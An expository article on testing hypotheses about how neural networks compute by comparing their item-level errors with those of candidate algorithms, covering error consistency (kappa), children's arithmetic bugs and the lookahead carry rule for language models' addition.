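# Comparing a neural network's errors with those of a candidate algorithm, item by item

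## Why equal accuracy does not show equal procedure

Item-level error comparison tests ideas about how a neural network gets its answers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts, so nobody wrote down the steps it takes and nobody can simply read them from the weights. An investigator can still guess the steps, write them as an ordinary program, and run the program and the network on the same questions. If the guess is right, the network should fail on the same questions as the program and give the same wrong answers. Psychologists used this method on people long before machine-learning researchers adopted it, mostly for networks that classify images.

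Overall accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly, is too coarse to show whether two systems use the same procedure. Two systems that each solve 300 of 400 addition problems, or 75%, could get the same 100 problems wrong, or they could have only four errors in common. In the first case, anyone who knew one system's errors would know exactly which problems the other gets wrong. In the second, the systems share fewer errors than expected by chance, since independent errors would overlap on about 25 problems. An overlap of four suggests that each system tends to do well on the problems the other gets wrong.

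### The four cells

An *item* is one input with a known correct answer, such as an addition problem or an image. A *candidate algorithm*, or candidate, is a proposed description of how the network gets its answers, written as a procedure that can run on any item. The procedure may be correct or flawed. A system's *error profile* lists the items it gets wrong and its wrong answer to each. Two systems have *matched accuracy* if they get the same share of items right, and a *joint error* is an item that both get wrong.

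Every item falls into one of four cells: both systems right, both wrong, only the first wrong, or only the second wrong. Here are the counts for the 400 addition problems, with the independent case added.

| | Same 100 errors | Independent errors (on average) | Four errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 300 | 225 | 204 |
| Only the first wrong | 0 | 75 | 96 |
| Only the second wrong | 0 | 75 | 96 |
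| Both wrong (joint errors) | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 100% | 62.5% | 52% |

Once the two accuracies are known, the number of items that both systems get wrong determines the rest of the table. If the first system makes *a* errors on *n* items, the second makes *b*, and both are wrong on *j* items, then only the first is wrong on *a* − *j* items, only the second is wrong on *b* − *j*, and both are right on *n* − *a* − *b* + *j*. The accuracies give *a* and *b* but do not determine *j*, which is the number that bears on whether the systems use the same procedure.

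*Observed agreement*, in the bottom row, is the fraction of items that both get right or both get wrong, following the formal definition in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026). The usual summary score, *error consistency* (κ), corrects observed agreement for the agreement expected from independent errors. A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means full agreement.

Equal accuracy with different errors also occurs in real data. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) compared a network with a group of people on 550 trials of judging whether two objects were the same. Each was right 96.18% of the time, making 21 errors. Their κ was 0.01, which at these accuracies means one joint error, about what chance would give. A second group of people, with 94.73% accuracy, had a κ of 0.163 with the first group, which means five joint errors where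 chance would again give about one. These counts are so small that one more joint error would have raised the network's κ to about 0.06. The gap between the two κ values is therefore only a hint, but the accuracies alone could not have provided it.

### Predicting the mistakes

If a network runs a given procedure, which items should it fail, and with what answers? Researchers who studied children's arithmetic had to answer the same question about pupils. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, give five sums from one child's work:

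- 41 + 9 = 50
- 328 + 917 = 1345
- 989 + 52 = 1141
- 66 + 887 = 1053
- 216 + 13 = 229

Two of the five answers are right, and the other three are each too large by exactly 100. The child adds every column correctly but never resets the carry to zero. In 328 + 917, the units make 15, so the child writes 5 and carries 1. The tens make 3, and the carry brings them to 4. The hundreds make 12, but the child adds the old carry again and writes 13. The first sum also has a carry, but its answer is right because there is no third column to add the old carry to. Brown and colleagues point out that the mistake is less absurd than it looks, since a child who keeps track of carries on their fingers may forget to bend them back.

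From this description, we can predict which sums the child will get wrong. A score alone is uninformative because it depends on the worksheet as much as on the child. Using the same procedure, the child would get everything right on a worksheet of sums without carries and everything wrong on a worksheet of three-digit sums with a carry out of the units column.

Another pupil in the same work wrote down the carry digit whenever a column produced one and dropped the units digit, so 2975 + 1828 came out as 3191 instead of 4803. For a good part of the school year, his teacher thought his arithmetic was random. Because that sum came from a word problem and the teacher saw only the final answer, the teacher also concluded that he had trouble with word problems. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils follow procedures remarkably well, but often the wrong ones. The boy's faulty rule gives the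 wrong answer for 17 + 8, yet he got that sum right, and they suspected that he counted up on his fingers for easy sums. A network may likewise use one procedure on some items and another on others, and a single candidate will then fit only part of its error profile.

On 201 + 399, the first faulty rule gives 700 and the second gives 591, while the correct answer is 600. The four-cell table counts this joint error as agreement, although the two procedures have little in common and only their wrong answers distinguish them.

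In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) used *bug* to mean a precisely defined faulty variant of a procedure. Saying that a pupil has a particular bug means predicting both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They accepted a bug only if it generated the answers to an entire test. Researchers had studied arithmetic errors since at least 1926, but Brown and VanLehn's group used computer programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to diagnose bugs in the work of thousands of students.

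They also distinguished bugs from *slips*. A slip is a random failure to follow a procedure, such as a single miscount by someone who knows how to carry. It may not recur when the same item is presented again, and no candidate algorithm can predict which item it will affect. If all of a network's errors were slips, comparing error profiles would be pointless.

Current models' errors are not purely random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that take images as input, running each three times on the same 300 images. The models had to follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. Runs of the same model largely agreed on which images it got wrong, with κ from 0.64 to 0.96 depending on the model. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the identical wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, which would hardly ever happen by chance with so many possible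 sequences. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested language models under changes such as paraphrase and reordered answer options. Of 2,014 errors, 1,213 (60%) fell in the group where the model's answers stayed consistent, mostly on one specific wrong answer. The other 801 came with unstable answers. A candidate algorithm therefore has many consistent errors to explain, but there is also a sizeable share of errors that no fixed procedure is likely to predict item by item.

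A repeated mistake has some stable cause, but the cause may lie in the item. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), people had to infer the rule behind each abstract puzzle from a few examples. On some puzzles, many of them submitted exactly the same wrong solution, probably because the examples also fitted a second, incorrect rule. Two systems can make the same mistake on such a puzzle and have little else in common.

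### Single trials and agreement between raters

A second source of the method is psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In 1964 the psychologist David Green argued that the field should try to predict a person's response to each individual stimulus, and not only the percentage correct. He called this "molecular" psychophysics and called the study of totals "molar". According to Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, Green also expected accuracy to stop being a good measure once models of perception improved. Hearing researchers continued to use the term "molecular". Berg (1992), in *A profile analysis model*, applied it to trial-by-trial analysis of how a listener's response depends on the stimulus. With this analysis he could estimate how much weight the listener gave to each frequency in a sound and how much of the response was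 noise.

In a classic hearing experiment, a listener tries to detect a tone in random noise. Every trial uses fresh noise, so the experimenter can compare a model with the listener only on averages. Davidson, Gilkey and colleagues (2006), in *Binaural detection with narrowband and wideband reproducible noise maskers*, instead reused 25 noise recordings, playing each one 96 times with the tone and 96 times without it in every listening condition. This allowed them to compare models with listeners sound by sound, which is a stricter test because a model can match the listeners' average responses and still fail on individual sounds. Their best model, which adds up the energy in several frequency bands, accounted for up to 90% of the variation between sounds. They still did not accept it as it stood, because energy-based models cannot explain how well people detect the tone in other sounds, where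 the overall loudness varies at random.

The scoring method comes from social science and medical research, where researchers often need to know how far two people agree when they rate the same cases. Two raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance, so in 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Geirhos and colleagues applied kappa to image-classifying networks and people, treating each system as a rater and "right" and "wrong" as the ratings. They found that the networks' errors matched the people's little better than chance. This measure, error consistency, has since become standard. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, note that the benchmark Brain-Score uses it to rank networks by how closely their behaviour resembles that of people. They also found that many of the published differences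 between vision networks were too small to be statistically significant, so such rankings need error bars.

### A program in place of a person

Most of these comparisons had people on at least one side. With a program there instead, the test becomes easier in several ways.

People get tired and may make more errors towards the end of a session. Two people who classify images in the same order would then appear to agree for a trivial reason, so Geirhos and colleagues advise shuffling the order for each participant. Their observers classified 160 images in some experiments and 1,280 in the largest. A program for column addition can do a million sums in any order with very little compute, so the only limit on the number of items is the compute needed to run the network.

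People are also noisy. On a hard detection task with two possible answers, they typically repeat their own earlier answer to an identical trial only about three times in four, where coin-flipping would give one in two. Experimenters still present the same stimulus twice and attribute any change in the answer to noise inside the person, as in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*. When a network and a person disagree on an item, the person may simply have made a random error. A program makes random errors only if the investigator builds them in, in which case the investigator knows how often they occur.

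The main advantage of comparing a network's errors with those of a candidate algorithm, rather than a person's, is that the algorithm's procedure is known, so a match would be more informative. The candidate also gives an exact answer to every item, so even one digit that is far from the network's is some evidence against the candidate if the network has no history of slips on that item. Agreement is weaker evidence, since different procedures can produce the same output.

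Comparing a network with a candidate algorithm instead of a person has drawbacks. A person actually solves the task, while a candidate is a guess about how the network solves it, and perhaps none of the proposed candidates is close. The candidate also has to make mistakes. If it is always right, there can be no joint errors, and observed agreement equals the network's accuracy. An investigator who thinks that a network adds by the ordinary school method can't test that by comparing its errors with those of a flawless adder. The hypothesis has to include some limit or fault, for instance that the carry gets lost after a certain number of columns.

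The work then goes roughly in this order. The investigator writes the candidate as a program that returns an answer for any item, and decides how to score agreement, both on which items the network fails and on the wrong answers it gives. A score of 0.4, for example, means little by itself, so the investigator next sets two reference values: the score an unrelated system would get merely because some items are hard for everybody, and the highest score a network that really followed the procedure could get despite its slips. The gap between these values largely determines how many items the test needs. The investigator then designs the items, including as many as possible on which rival candidates give different answers, and finally compares the rivals on the network's actual responses.

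## Turning a hypothesised procedure into predicted answers

A hypothesis about a network usually starts as a sentence, such as "when it adds, the model looks only one column ahead for a carry". A program that implements it must return an answer for every item or, where the hypothesis allows several answers, a probability for each answer. The programmer must make decisions that the sentence leaves out, and some of them change the predictions substantially.

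The hypothesis about carries comes from *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), which studied language models. These networks write text piece by piece from left to right. People add from right to left, so they have each carry when they need it. A language model that writes only the answer has to start with the leading digit, which may depend on a carry from columns it has not reached yet. Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models handle this by checking only the next column to the right.

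### The lookahead rule as a program

Take two three-digit numbers, and let *t* be the sum of their tens digits, leaving out any carry from the units. The units column can pass on either 0 or 1, so the carry into the hundreds must be one of these two values, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

⌊*t* / 10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + 1) / 10⌋

If the two values are equal, the rule uses that value. If they differ, which happens only when *t* is 9, the rule picks either one with equal probability. It then adds the carry to the two hundreds digits.

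For 147 + 293, *t* is 4 + 9 = 13. The carry is 1 whatever the units are, because 1.3 and 1.4 both round down to 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the correct sum, 440. For 147 + 255, *t* is 4 + 5 = 9. The carry now depends on the units, which the rule ignores, because 0.9 rounds down to 0 but 1.0 stays 1. The rule gives a hundreds digit of 3 or 4, each half the time, and the correct sum is 402.

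In Python, the whole candidate takes a few lines:

```
def predict(a, b):
    a2, a1, a0 = a // 100, a // 10 % 10, a % 10
    b2, b1, b0 = b // 100, b // 10 % 10, b % 10
    units = (a0 + b0) % 10
    tens = (a1 + b1 + (a0 + b0) // 10) % 10
    carries = {(a1 + b1) // 10, (a1 + b1 + 1) // 10}
    return {100 * (a2 + b2 + c) + 10 * tens + units: 1 / len(carries)
            for c in carries}
```

For 147 + 293 the program returns 440 with probability 1. For 147 + 255 it returns 302 and 402, each with probability 0.5.

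Even this short program includes a rule that the published formula lacks. Taken literally, the formula would require a coin flip for the tens digit whenever the units add up to 9, even though there is no column further right to carry from. The program therefore calculates the tens digit exactly.

The program also works out each digit separately, while a language model writes its second digit after, and partly because of, its first. In the revised version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues describe what tends to happen after a wrong start. On 246 + 155 = 401, a model that begins with 3 continues to 391, where the program would give 301. On 256 + 142 = 398, a model that begins with 4 writes 400, where the program would give 498. They explain that the model keeps the result numerically close to the correct one, but this does not specify which close number it will write. A program that simply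 chose the closest number with the same first digit would correctly predict 400 in the second example, but would predict 399 instead of 391 in the first.

### Expected accuracy on the leading digit

The rule gets the hundreds digit right unless *t* is 9, and then it is right half the time. Its expected accuracy therefore depends on how often *t* is 9. Baeumel and colleagues note that *t* can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and calculate

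(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%.

This treats all 19 sums as equally common, but only one pair of digits adds up to 0, while ten pairs add up to 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0). If all 100 pairs are equally likely, *t* is 9 in 10% of items, and the expected accuracy is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 95%. The problems in the paper all have results below 1,000, which lowers the figure only to 94.9% if the numbers are otherwise random.

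The same correction applies to sums of more numbers. With four numbers, the carry from the units can be as large as 3, so the carry into the hundreds is uncertain whenever the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. A sum of random digits is equally likely to end in any digit, so these three endings make up 30% of items, and the expected accuracy is 85%. Baeumel and colleagues get 87.8% because they count nine such sums among the 37 possible ones, as if all were equally likely. For *k* numbers, with *k* from 2 to 10, the expected accuracy is 1 − (*k* − 1)/20.

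The figures below are the models' measured accuracies on the leading digit for two numbers, from sets of 5,000 problems. Each prompt contained either a problem alone (zero-shot) or one solved example followed by a problem (one-shot).

| Model | Version of the paper | Zero-shot | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | first | 97.12% | 98.04% |
| Mistral-7B | first | 94.60% | 97.46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | revised | 92.20% | 94.60% |
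| Gemma-2-9B | revised | 98.80% | 99.20% |
| Mistral-7B | revised | 94.00% | 96.20% |

The rule predicts 95% accuracy, but in the first version of their paper Baeumel and colleagues miscalculated this as 97.4% and wrote that it matches the accuracies of Gemma and Mistral "almost exactly". Gemma-7B's 97.12% is close to the incorrect figure. Among the zero-shot results in that version, however, Mistral's 94.60% is the closest to 95%, and Gemma's is two points too high. Correcting the arithmetic changed which model seems to follow the rule, although the rule and the models' answers stayed the same. The measured accuracies range from 92% to 99%, so some model will be close to almost any prediction in that range.

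With four numbers, Gemma-7B got the hundreds digit right in 83.4% of zero-shot and 90.7% of one-shot problems, and Mistral in 79.2% and 81.4%. Gemma's zero-shot accuracy is close to the corrected 85%, but a single solved example raised it well above that, so matched accuracy is again weak evidence for a candidate.

A measured accuracy can still be evidence against a candidate if it is higher than the candidate could reach. Suppose a procedure ignores the units column but makes the best possible choice when *t* is 9. Of the 100 pairs of units digits, 55 produce no carry, so the best choice is never to carry. That gives an accuracy of 95.5%, or about 96.1% when results must stay below 1,000. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, and with 5,000 problems, chance would rarely change the score by more than about half a point. The model must therefore use something beyond the next column on at least some items.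 In the revised version, Baeumel and colleagues call the rule an upper bound on performance, but this model clearly exceeds it when adding two numbers.

### When the rule leaves the answer open

The lookahead rule settles ties with a fair coin, which the verbal hypothesis doesn't require. A model could look one column ahead and then, in doubtful cases, never carry, always carry, or choose whichever is more likely given random digits. The choice hardly affects accuracy with two numbers, but with four, always choosing the likelier carry would raise it from 85% to about 95%, a far bigger change than correcting the average makes. It would also change the errors. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry is 2 or 3. The coin makes the leading digit 8 half the time, while a model that always chose the likelier carry, 2, would get 8 every time.

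A probability of 0.5 can also mean two things. The network's answer to 147 + 255 may vary from run to run, or the network may give the same answer every time and the investigator doesn't know what determines it. Baeumel and colleagues ran the models at a low temperature, which makes outputs nearly deterministic, so their 0.5 is better read as ignorance. A better candidate algorithm could then replace the 0.5 with a rule that predicts the network's choice on each item.

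Suppose instead that a network carries with some probability *q*, not necessarily one half, whenever *t* is 9. It then gets a share *q* of the items that need the carry right, and a share 1 − *q* of those that don't, so the two accuracies must add up to 100%. On item sets of both kinds that Baeumel and colleagues built to test the rule, Gemma-2-9B got 94% and 80%, Mistral 77% and 71%, and Gemma-2-2B 68% and 75%. These pairs add up to 174%, 148% and 143%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to carry when unsure. This would explain its high score on the items that need a carry, but it should have lowered its score on the others by the same amount. No value of *q* fits these results, so the models probably use some information from the units.

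The next column still clearly matters. In Gemma-2-9B, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the activity of neurons that handle the tens digit with their activity from a problem in which the tens produce a carry. This raised by 48.8 percentage points the probability that the model would give a hundreds digit one higher. So the coin flip is the main part of the procedure that needs replacing.

One replacement is a graded rule, in which errors become more likely as the sum of the lower digits gets closer to the point where the carry changes. In 147 + 255, the lower digits make 47 + 55 = 102, just above 100. If the model estimates that sum only roughly, it will often go wrong when the sum is near 100 and seldom when it is 90 or 108, although the tens digits can add up to 9 in all these cases. It would then be right more than half the time when *t* is 9, as the models were. *Close enough?* (2026),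 a study of multiplication, cites earlier work from the same year that found such a pattern in ten-digit addition, with many errors near the boundary and very few elsewhere. However, a graded rule needs an extra parameter for how rough the model's estimate is.

A candidate also needs a stated scope. Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit result as a single token, so it doesn't have to produce the hundreds digit before the others. It got every hundreds digit right on the items where *t* is 9. Those items can't test a lookahead rule for Llama-3, so Baeumel and colleagues had to use six-digit numbers instead.

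### Slips and fitted parameters

The program above makes no errors unless *t* is 9, but a real network sometimes makes errors at other values of *t*. To allow for this, the investigator can add a slip rate *s*, the chance of a slip on any given item. The investigator also has to specify what a slip produces, for example any wrong digit with equal probability, or usually a neighbouring digit.

A parameter like *s* can be fixed or fitted. The investigator sets a *fixed* parameter before looking at the network's answers, like the fair coin in the lookahead rule, and chooses a *fitted* parameter to make the candidate's output agree with the network's. Fitted parameters are often necessary because nobody knows a network's slip rate in advance, but agreement that comes from fitting is not evidence for the candidate.

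Two fitted parameters are already enough to make accuracy useless as a test of the lookahead rule. Let *g* be the chance of choosing the right carry when *t* is 9, and assume that a slip always produces a wrong leading digit. Then

accuracy = (1 − *s*) × (0.90 + 0.10*g*).

Mistral's 94.0% in the revised paper fits a fair coin (*g* = 0.5) with a slip rate *s* of 1.1%. It fits equally well if *g* is 0.74, about Mistral's average on the two item sets where *t* is 9, and *s* is 3.5%. The two versions of the candidate have the same accuracy, but items where *t* is 9 account for 84% of the errors in the fair-coin version and only 48% in the other. An investigator who fits *s* and *g* to the overall accuracy can therefore still test the candidate on how the errors are distributed over the items.

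Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, did something similar with 2025 frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. They looked at *close carries*, columns whose total is 9 or 10, just below or at the point where a carry begins. Their candidate algorithm writes the answer from left to right. At each close carry, it makes an error with probability *p*, either carrying when the total is 9 or failing to carry when the total is 10. It makes no other errors, so with *n* close carries, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

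They chose problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and set *p* for each model so that the candidate's error rate matched the model's. If a model got half of these problems right, *p* would be about 4.5%. Fitting *p* this way guarantees that the accuracies match, but the candidate also predicts where the first error falls, because the first error can only come at a later close carry if all the earlier ones were correct. The chance of exactly *i* correct close carries before the first error is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*, so with *p* at 4.5% the first error should come at the first close carry nearly twice as often as at the last.

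The measured positions often followed this curve closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer errors than predicted at the final close carry. Bie and colleagues fitted and tested *p* on the same problems, which is usually risky, but the fitted error rate doesn't determine the positions, so the candidate could still have failed. They also left out problems in which the model made any other kind of error, so the result supports the candidate only as an account of carrying errors.

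Misaligned numbers account for many of the other errors. The candidate for these errors shifts one number sideways before adding, so 555555 + 123456 might become 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Models tend to make further errors later in an answer, so Bie and colleagues required only the first six digits to match, for any shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time. A candidate combining misalignment and close carries would cover 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors but only 62.9% of GPT-5's.

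Where a parameter does affect the patterns under test, it is safer to fit the parameter on some items and test the candidate on others. A parameter like *q* can be fitted using the wrong digits themselves. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses a model's error to infer the carry it used. A digit one too low means that the carry was one too small, and a digit one too high means that it was one too large.

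### Faulty subtraction as an edited program

The lookahead rule started from a guess about how language models cope with writing from left to right. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, produced candidate procedures for pupils' subtraction more systematically. They wrote the correct procedure as a network of smaller procedures that a computer could run, then changed one or more of them. Each change produced a bug, and the BUGGY program could run the altered procedure on any problem to predict what a pupil with that bug would write.

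VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, examines a subtraction bug called Always-Borrow-Left. In 365 − 109, the units need a borrow, and the correct procedure takes it from the 6 in the tens column, which leads to 256. A pupil with this bug takes it from the leftmost digit, the 3, and gets 166. The faulty program differs from the correct one only in borrowing from "the leftmost column" instead of "the next column to the left". In two-column problems such as 65 − 19, these are the same column, so both programs give 46. VanLehn thinks the bug arises because the pupils' textbooks introduced borrowing with only two-column problems. Six of the 375 pupils with bugs in his sample had this one.

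One edit can predict errors in several tasks, because a larger skill can reuse the edited part. The boy who wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit when adding did the same when multiplying. Brown and colleagues report that in 68 × 46, he worked out 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote down the 4.

Predicting answers with the edited programs relied on a pupil's procedure staying the same, but it often changed. VanLehn found that bugs could appear and disappear within days or even in the middle of a test, often without any teaching in between, and that one bug could turn into another. He called this *bug migration*. On one test, a pupil borrowed without reducing any other digit in three problems, put the borrow in the correct place in the next two, and showed Always-Borrow-Left in seven later ones.

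In VanLehn's explanation, the pupil has a stable procedure with a gap. Having seen only two-column problems, the pupil has learned to borrow from the column that is both next to the current one and leftmost. In 365 − 109 no column is both, so the pupil reaches what VanLehn calls an *impasse* and improvises. Dropping "next to" gives 166, dropping "leftmost" gives the correct 256, and skipping the step of reducing a column gives 266. A program for this pupil should therefore return all three answers, much as the lookahead program returns two for 147 + 255. If the investigator instead picks a single bug, the program will seem wrong on many items even though the pupil's procedure never changed.

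Researchers using DEBUGGY found 76 different subtraction bugs, but many pupils fitted none of the available descriptions. According to Orey and Burton's *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992), such programs, including Brown and Burton's, failed to diagnose about half of the children.

The freedom to edit a program also makes overfitting easier. Brown and VanLehn called their catalogue an "ad hoc theory" of bugs because they had deliberately described the bugs in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find. Someone who searches all 2,850 possible pairs of the 76 bugs for the best match to a short test is fitting the program itself, even if it contains no adjustable number. The same is true when a computer does the search, as in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). The remedy is again to test the chosen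 program on new items. Brown and colleagues did this on a small scale with the child who never reset the carry, asking readers to work out the bug from five sums and then use it to predict the child's answers to two more.

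## Measuring agreement on which items are wrong

Error consistency (κ) compares the candidate's right/wrong marks with the network's, so it depends only on four counts: the items both get right, the items both get wrong, the items only the candidate gets wrong, and the items only the network gets wrong. Suppose a candidate and a network each solve 300 of 400 addition problems, and 60 of the problems they get wrong are the same. Their marks then agree on 320 problems, or 80%. Independent errors at the same accuracy would give 62.5% agreement on average, so κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47.

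| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Candidate wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The two agree on 260 + 60 = 320 items, so the observed agreement is 0.80. With independent errors, both would be right with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and both wrong with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which adds up to an expected agreement of 0.625. This gives

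κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.175 / 0.375 ≈ 0.47.

The calculation also works directly on counts. With *n* items, *a* errors by the candidate, *b* errors by the network and *j* joint errors,

κ = 2(*nj* − *ab*) / [*a*(*n* − *b*) + *b*(*n* − *a*)].

In the example this is 28,000 / 60,000, again about 0.47. κ is positive whenever *j* is larger than *ab*/*n*, the number of joint errors expected by chance, which is 25 here.

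The denominator is worth checking when copying the formula from a paper, because Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, print it incorrectly as *a*(*n* − *a*) + *b*(*n* − *b*). This is too small by (*a* − *b*)², so their version equals Cohen's kappa only when the two systems have the same accuracy. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, give the correct form.

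### What a κ of 0.47 means

The simplest reading is as an excess over chance. If the errors were independent, the candidate and the network would disagree on 37.5% of the 400 items, or 150. They actually disagree on 80, so 70 of the 150 expected disagreements are missing, and 70/150 is 0.47. In general, κ is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, because

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 1 − (1 − observed) / (1 − expected).

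One can also estimate the expected disagreement by simulation. *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of models with people on questions about images, does this with 100 simulated responders for each model. Each responder has exactly the model's accuracy but makes its errors on random items. The ratio of real to simulated disagreement is then close to 1 − κ.

κ is also a rescaled covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Let *r* be 1 on an item that the candidate gets right and 0 on one that it gets wrong, and let *s* be the same for the network. The expression

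*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) = 1 − *r* − *s* + 2*rs*

is 1 if the two agree on the item and 0 if they don't, so its average over all items is the observed agreement. The expected agreement has the same form, except that the product of the two accuracies replaces the average of *rs*. Subtracting one from the other leaves twice the average of *rs* minus the product of the accuracies, and that difference is the covariance of *r* and *s*. Therefore

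κ = 2 Cov(*r*, *s*) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the example, both systems are right on 65% of items and the product of their accuracies is 0.5625, so the covariance is 0.0875. Doubling it gives the 0.175 from before.

This form is useful because *r* can be a fraction. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 vision models with ten people who had to recognise objects from their silhouettes. For each image, they set *r* to the share of people who got it right. The resulting κ differed by at most 0.013 from the average of ten separate comparisons, one with each person.

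The formula works the same way for a candidate that returns probabilities. On random three-digit sums, the lookahead rule is certain to be right on 90% of items and has an even chance on the other 10%. Suppose a network follows this rule but makes its own random choices on the uncertain items. Its accuracy is 95%, and the average of *rs* is 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925. The covariance is 0.925 − 0.95² = 0.0225, so κ is 0.045 / 0.095, or 0.47. The network in the 400-item example has the same κ, but there the candidate makes definite predictions and the network departs from them on 80 items, so κ alone cannot distinguish the two situations.

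Klein and colleagues proposed a third reading, in which κ is a *copy probability*. In their model, the network copies the candidate's response with probability *c* and otherwise responds independently. For right/wrong marks, this means the network matches the candidate's success or failure on the copied items and errs with a fixed probability *u* on the rest, whatever the candidate did. It therefore errs on a share *c* + (1 − *c*)*u* of the items the candidate fails and (1 − *c*)*u* of the items the candidate gets right. The difference between these shares is *c*.

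In the example, the network errs on 60 of the 100 items that the candidate fails and on 40 of the other 300. The shares are 60% and 13.3%, and the difference is 0.467, which is exactly κ. To see why, let *x* be the candidate's share of errors and *y* the network's. For any two sets of right/wrong marks, the covariance is *x*(1 − *x*) times the difference between the two shares, so here it is *c* × *x*(1 − *x*). Putting this into the covariance formula gives

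κ = *c* × *f*, where *f* = 2*x*(1 − *x*) / [*x*(1 − *y*) + *y*(1 − *x*)].

If the accuracies are equal, *x* = *y*, so *f* is 1 and κ equals the copy probability. The factor *f* is also 1 if the candidate fails half the items, however accurate the network is. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers who compare networks with people to choose conditions in which the people get half the answers right. Such conditions are much easier to find with a candidate algorithm, because the investigator can count its failures before running the network.

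A copy probability of 0.47 doesn't mean any copying took place. The same four counts could come from a network that ran the candidate's procedure on a random 47% of items and an unrelated procedure on the rest, or from one that shares no steps with the candidate but tends to get the same kinds of sums wrong.

### Perfect scores and unequal accuracies

If both systems are perfect, the expected agreement is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, so κ is undefined. If exactly one is perfect, as when a flawless adder is compared with a network that makes errors, κ is 0 because the perfect system's marks never vary and so can't covary with the other's. κ is also 0 if exactly one system is always wrong.

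κ also has to shrink as one system gets close to perfect. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) makes this point about networks and people, and works out the highest κ that a model could reach at each level of accuracy on a standard set of distorted images.

The cap exists because joint errors can't outnumber the errors of the more accurate system. Suppose a candidate with 95% accuracy fails 20 of the 400 problems, and a network with 75% accuracy fails the same 20 and 80 more. The observed agreement is (20 + 300) / 400 = 0.80, as in the first example, but the expected agreement is now 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725. κ is therefore 0.075 / 0.275, or 0.27, the highest value that any network with 75% accuracy could reach against this candidate.

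If *s* is the smaller of the two shares of errors and *l* the larger, the highest possible κ is

2*s*(1 − *l*) / (*s* + *l* − 2*sl*).

For a candidate with 95% accuracy, this gives the following limits:

| Network's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 85% | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.10 |

Even a gap of five percentage points in accuracy lowers the limit on κ by more than a third. Geirhos and colleagues also published bounds on κ, but theirs depend only on the expected agreement and can be much looser. Two systems that are each about 83.5% accurate have the same expected agreement as the pair in the example, 0.725, yet they can reach a κ of 1. The example's limit of 0.27 therefore can't be worked out from the expected agreement alone.

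κ also has a lower limit that depends on accuracy. It can reach −1 only if both systems are right exactly half the time, although Klein and colleagues write that two systems with equal accuracies can have any κ from −1 to 1. Two systems with 75% accuracy and no joint errors have a κ of −0.33, and at 95% accuracy the lowest possible value is −0.05. A κ just below zero may therefore mean that two accurate systems share no errors.

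These limits affect published comparisons. Athreya and Malladi write that accuracy and κ "are free to vary independently", but they can do so only within the limits. The ten people in their silhouette task averaged 71.9% accuracy, so a model with 95% accuracy could not have had a κ above 0.24 with them. Pairs of people averaged a κ of 0.49, which no model more than about 89% accurate could have reached. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four reached that level. Some of the others may have fallen short simply because they made too few errors. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) similarly attributes part of the low κ that Geirhos and colleagues found between networks and people to their large differences in accuracy.

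Dividing κ by *f* gives the copy probability, but when the accuracies differ, the result depends on which system is assumed to copy the other. For the 95% candidate and the 75% network, *f* is 0.35 if the network copies the candidate, and the copy probability is 0.79. If the candidate copies the network, *f* is 1.36 and the copy probability is 0.20. Taken literally, 0.79 describes a network that copies the candidate on 79% of items and is wrong on all the others. This is implausible for a real network, so the copy probability here is better read as the difference between the network's error rates on the items the candidate fails (100%) and on the rest (21%).

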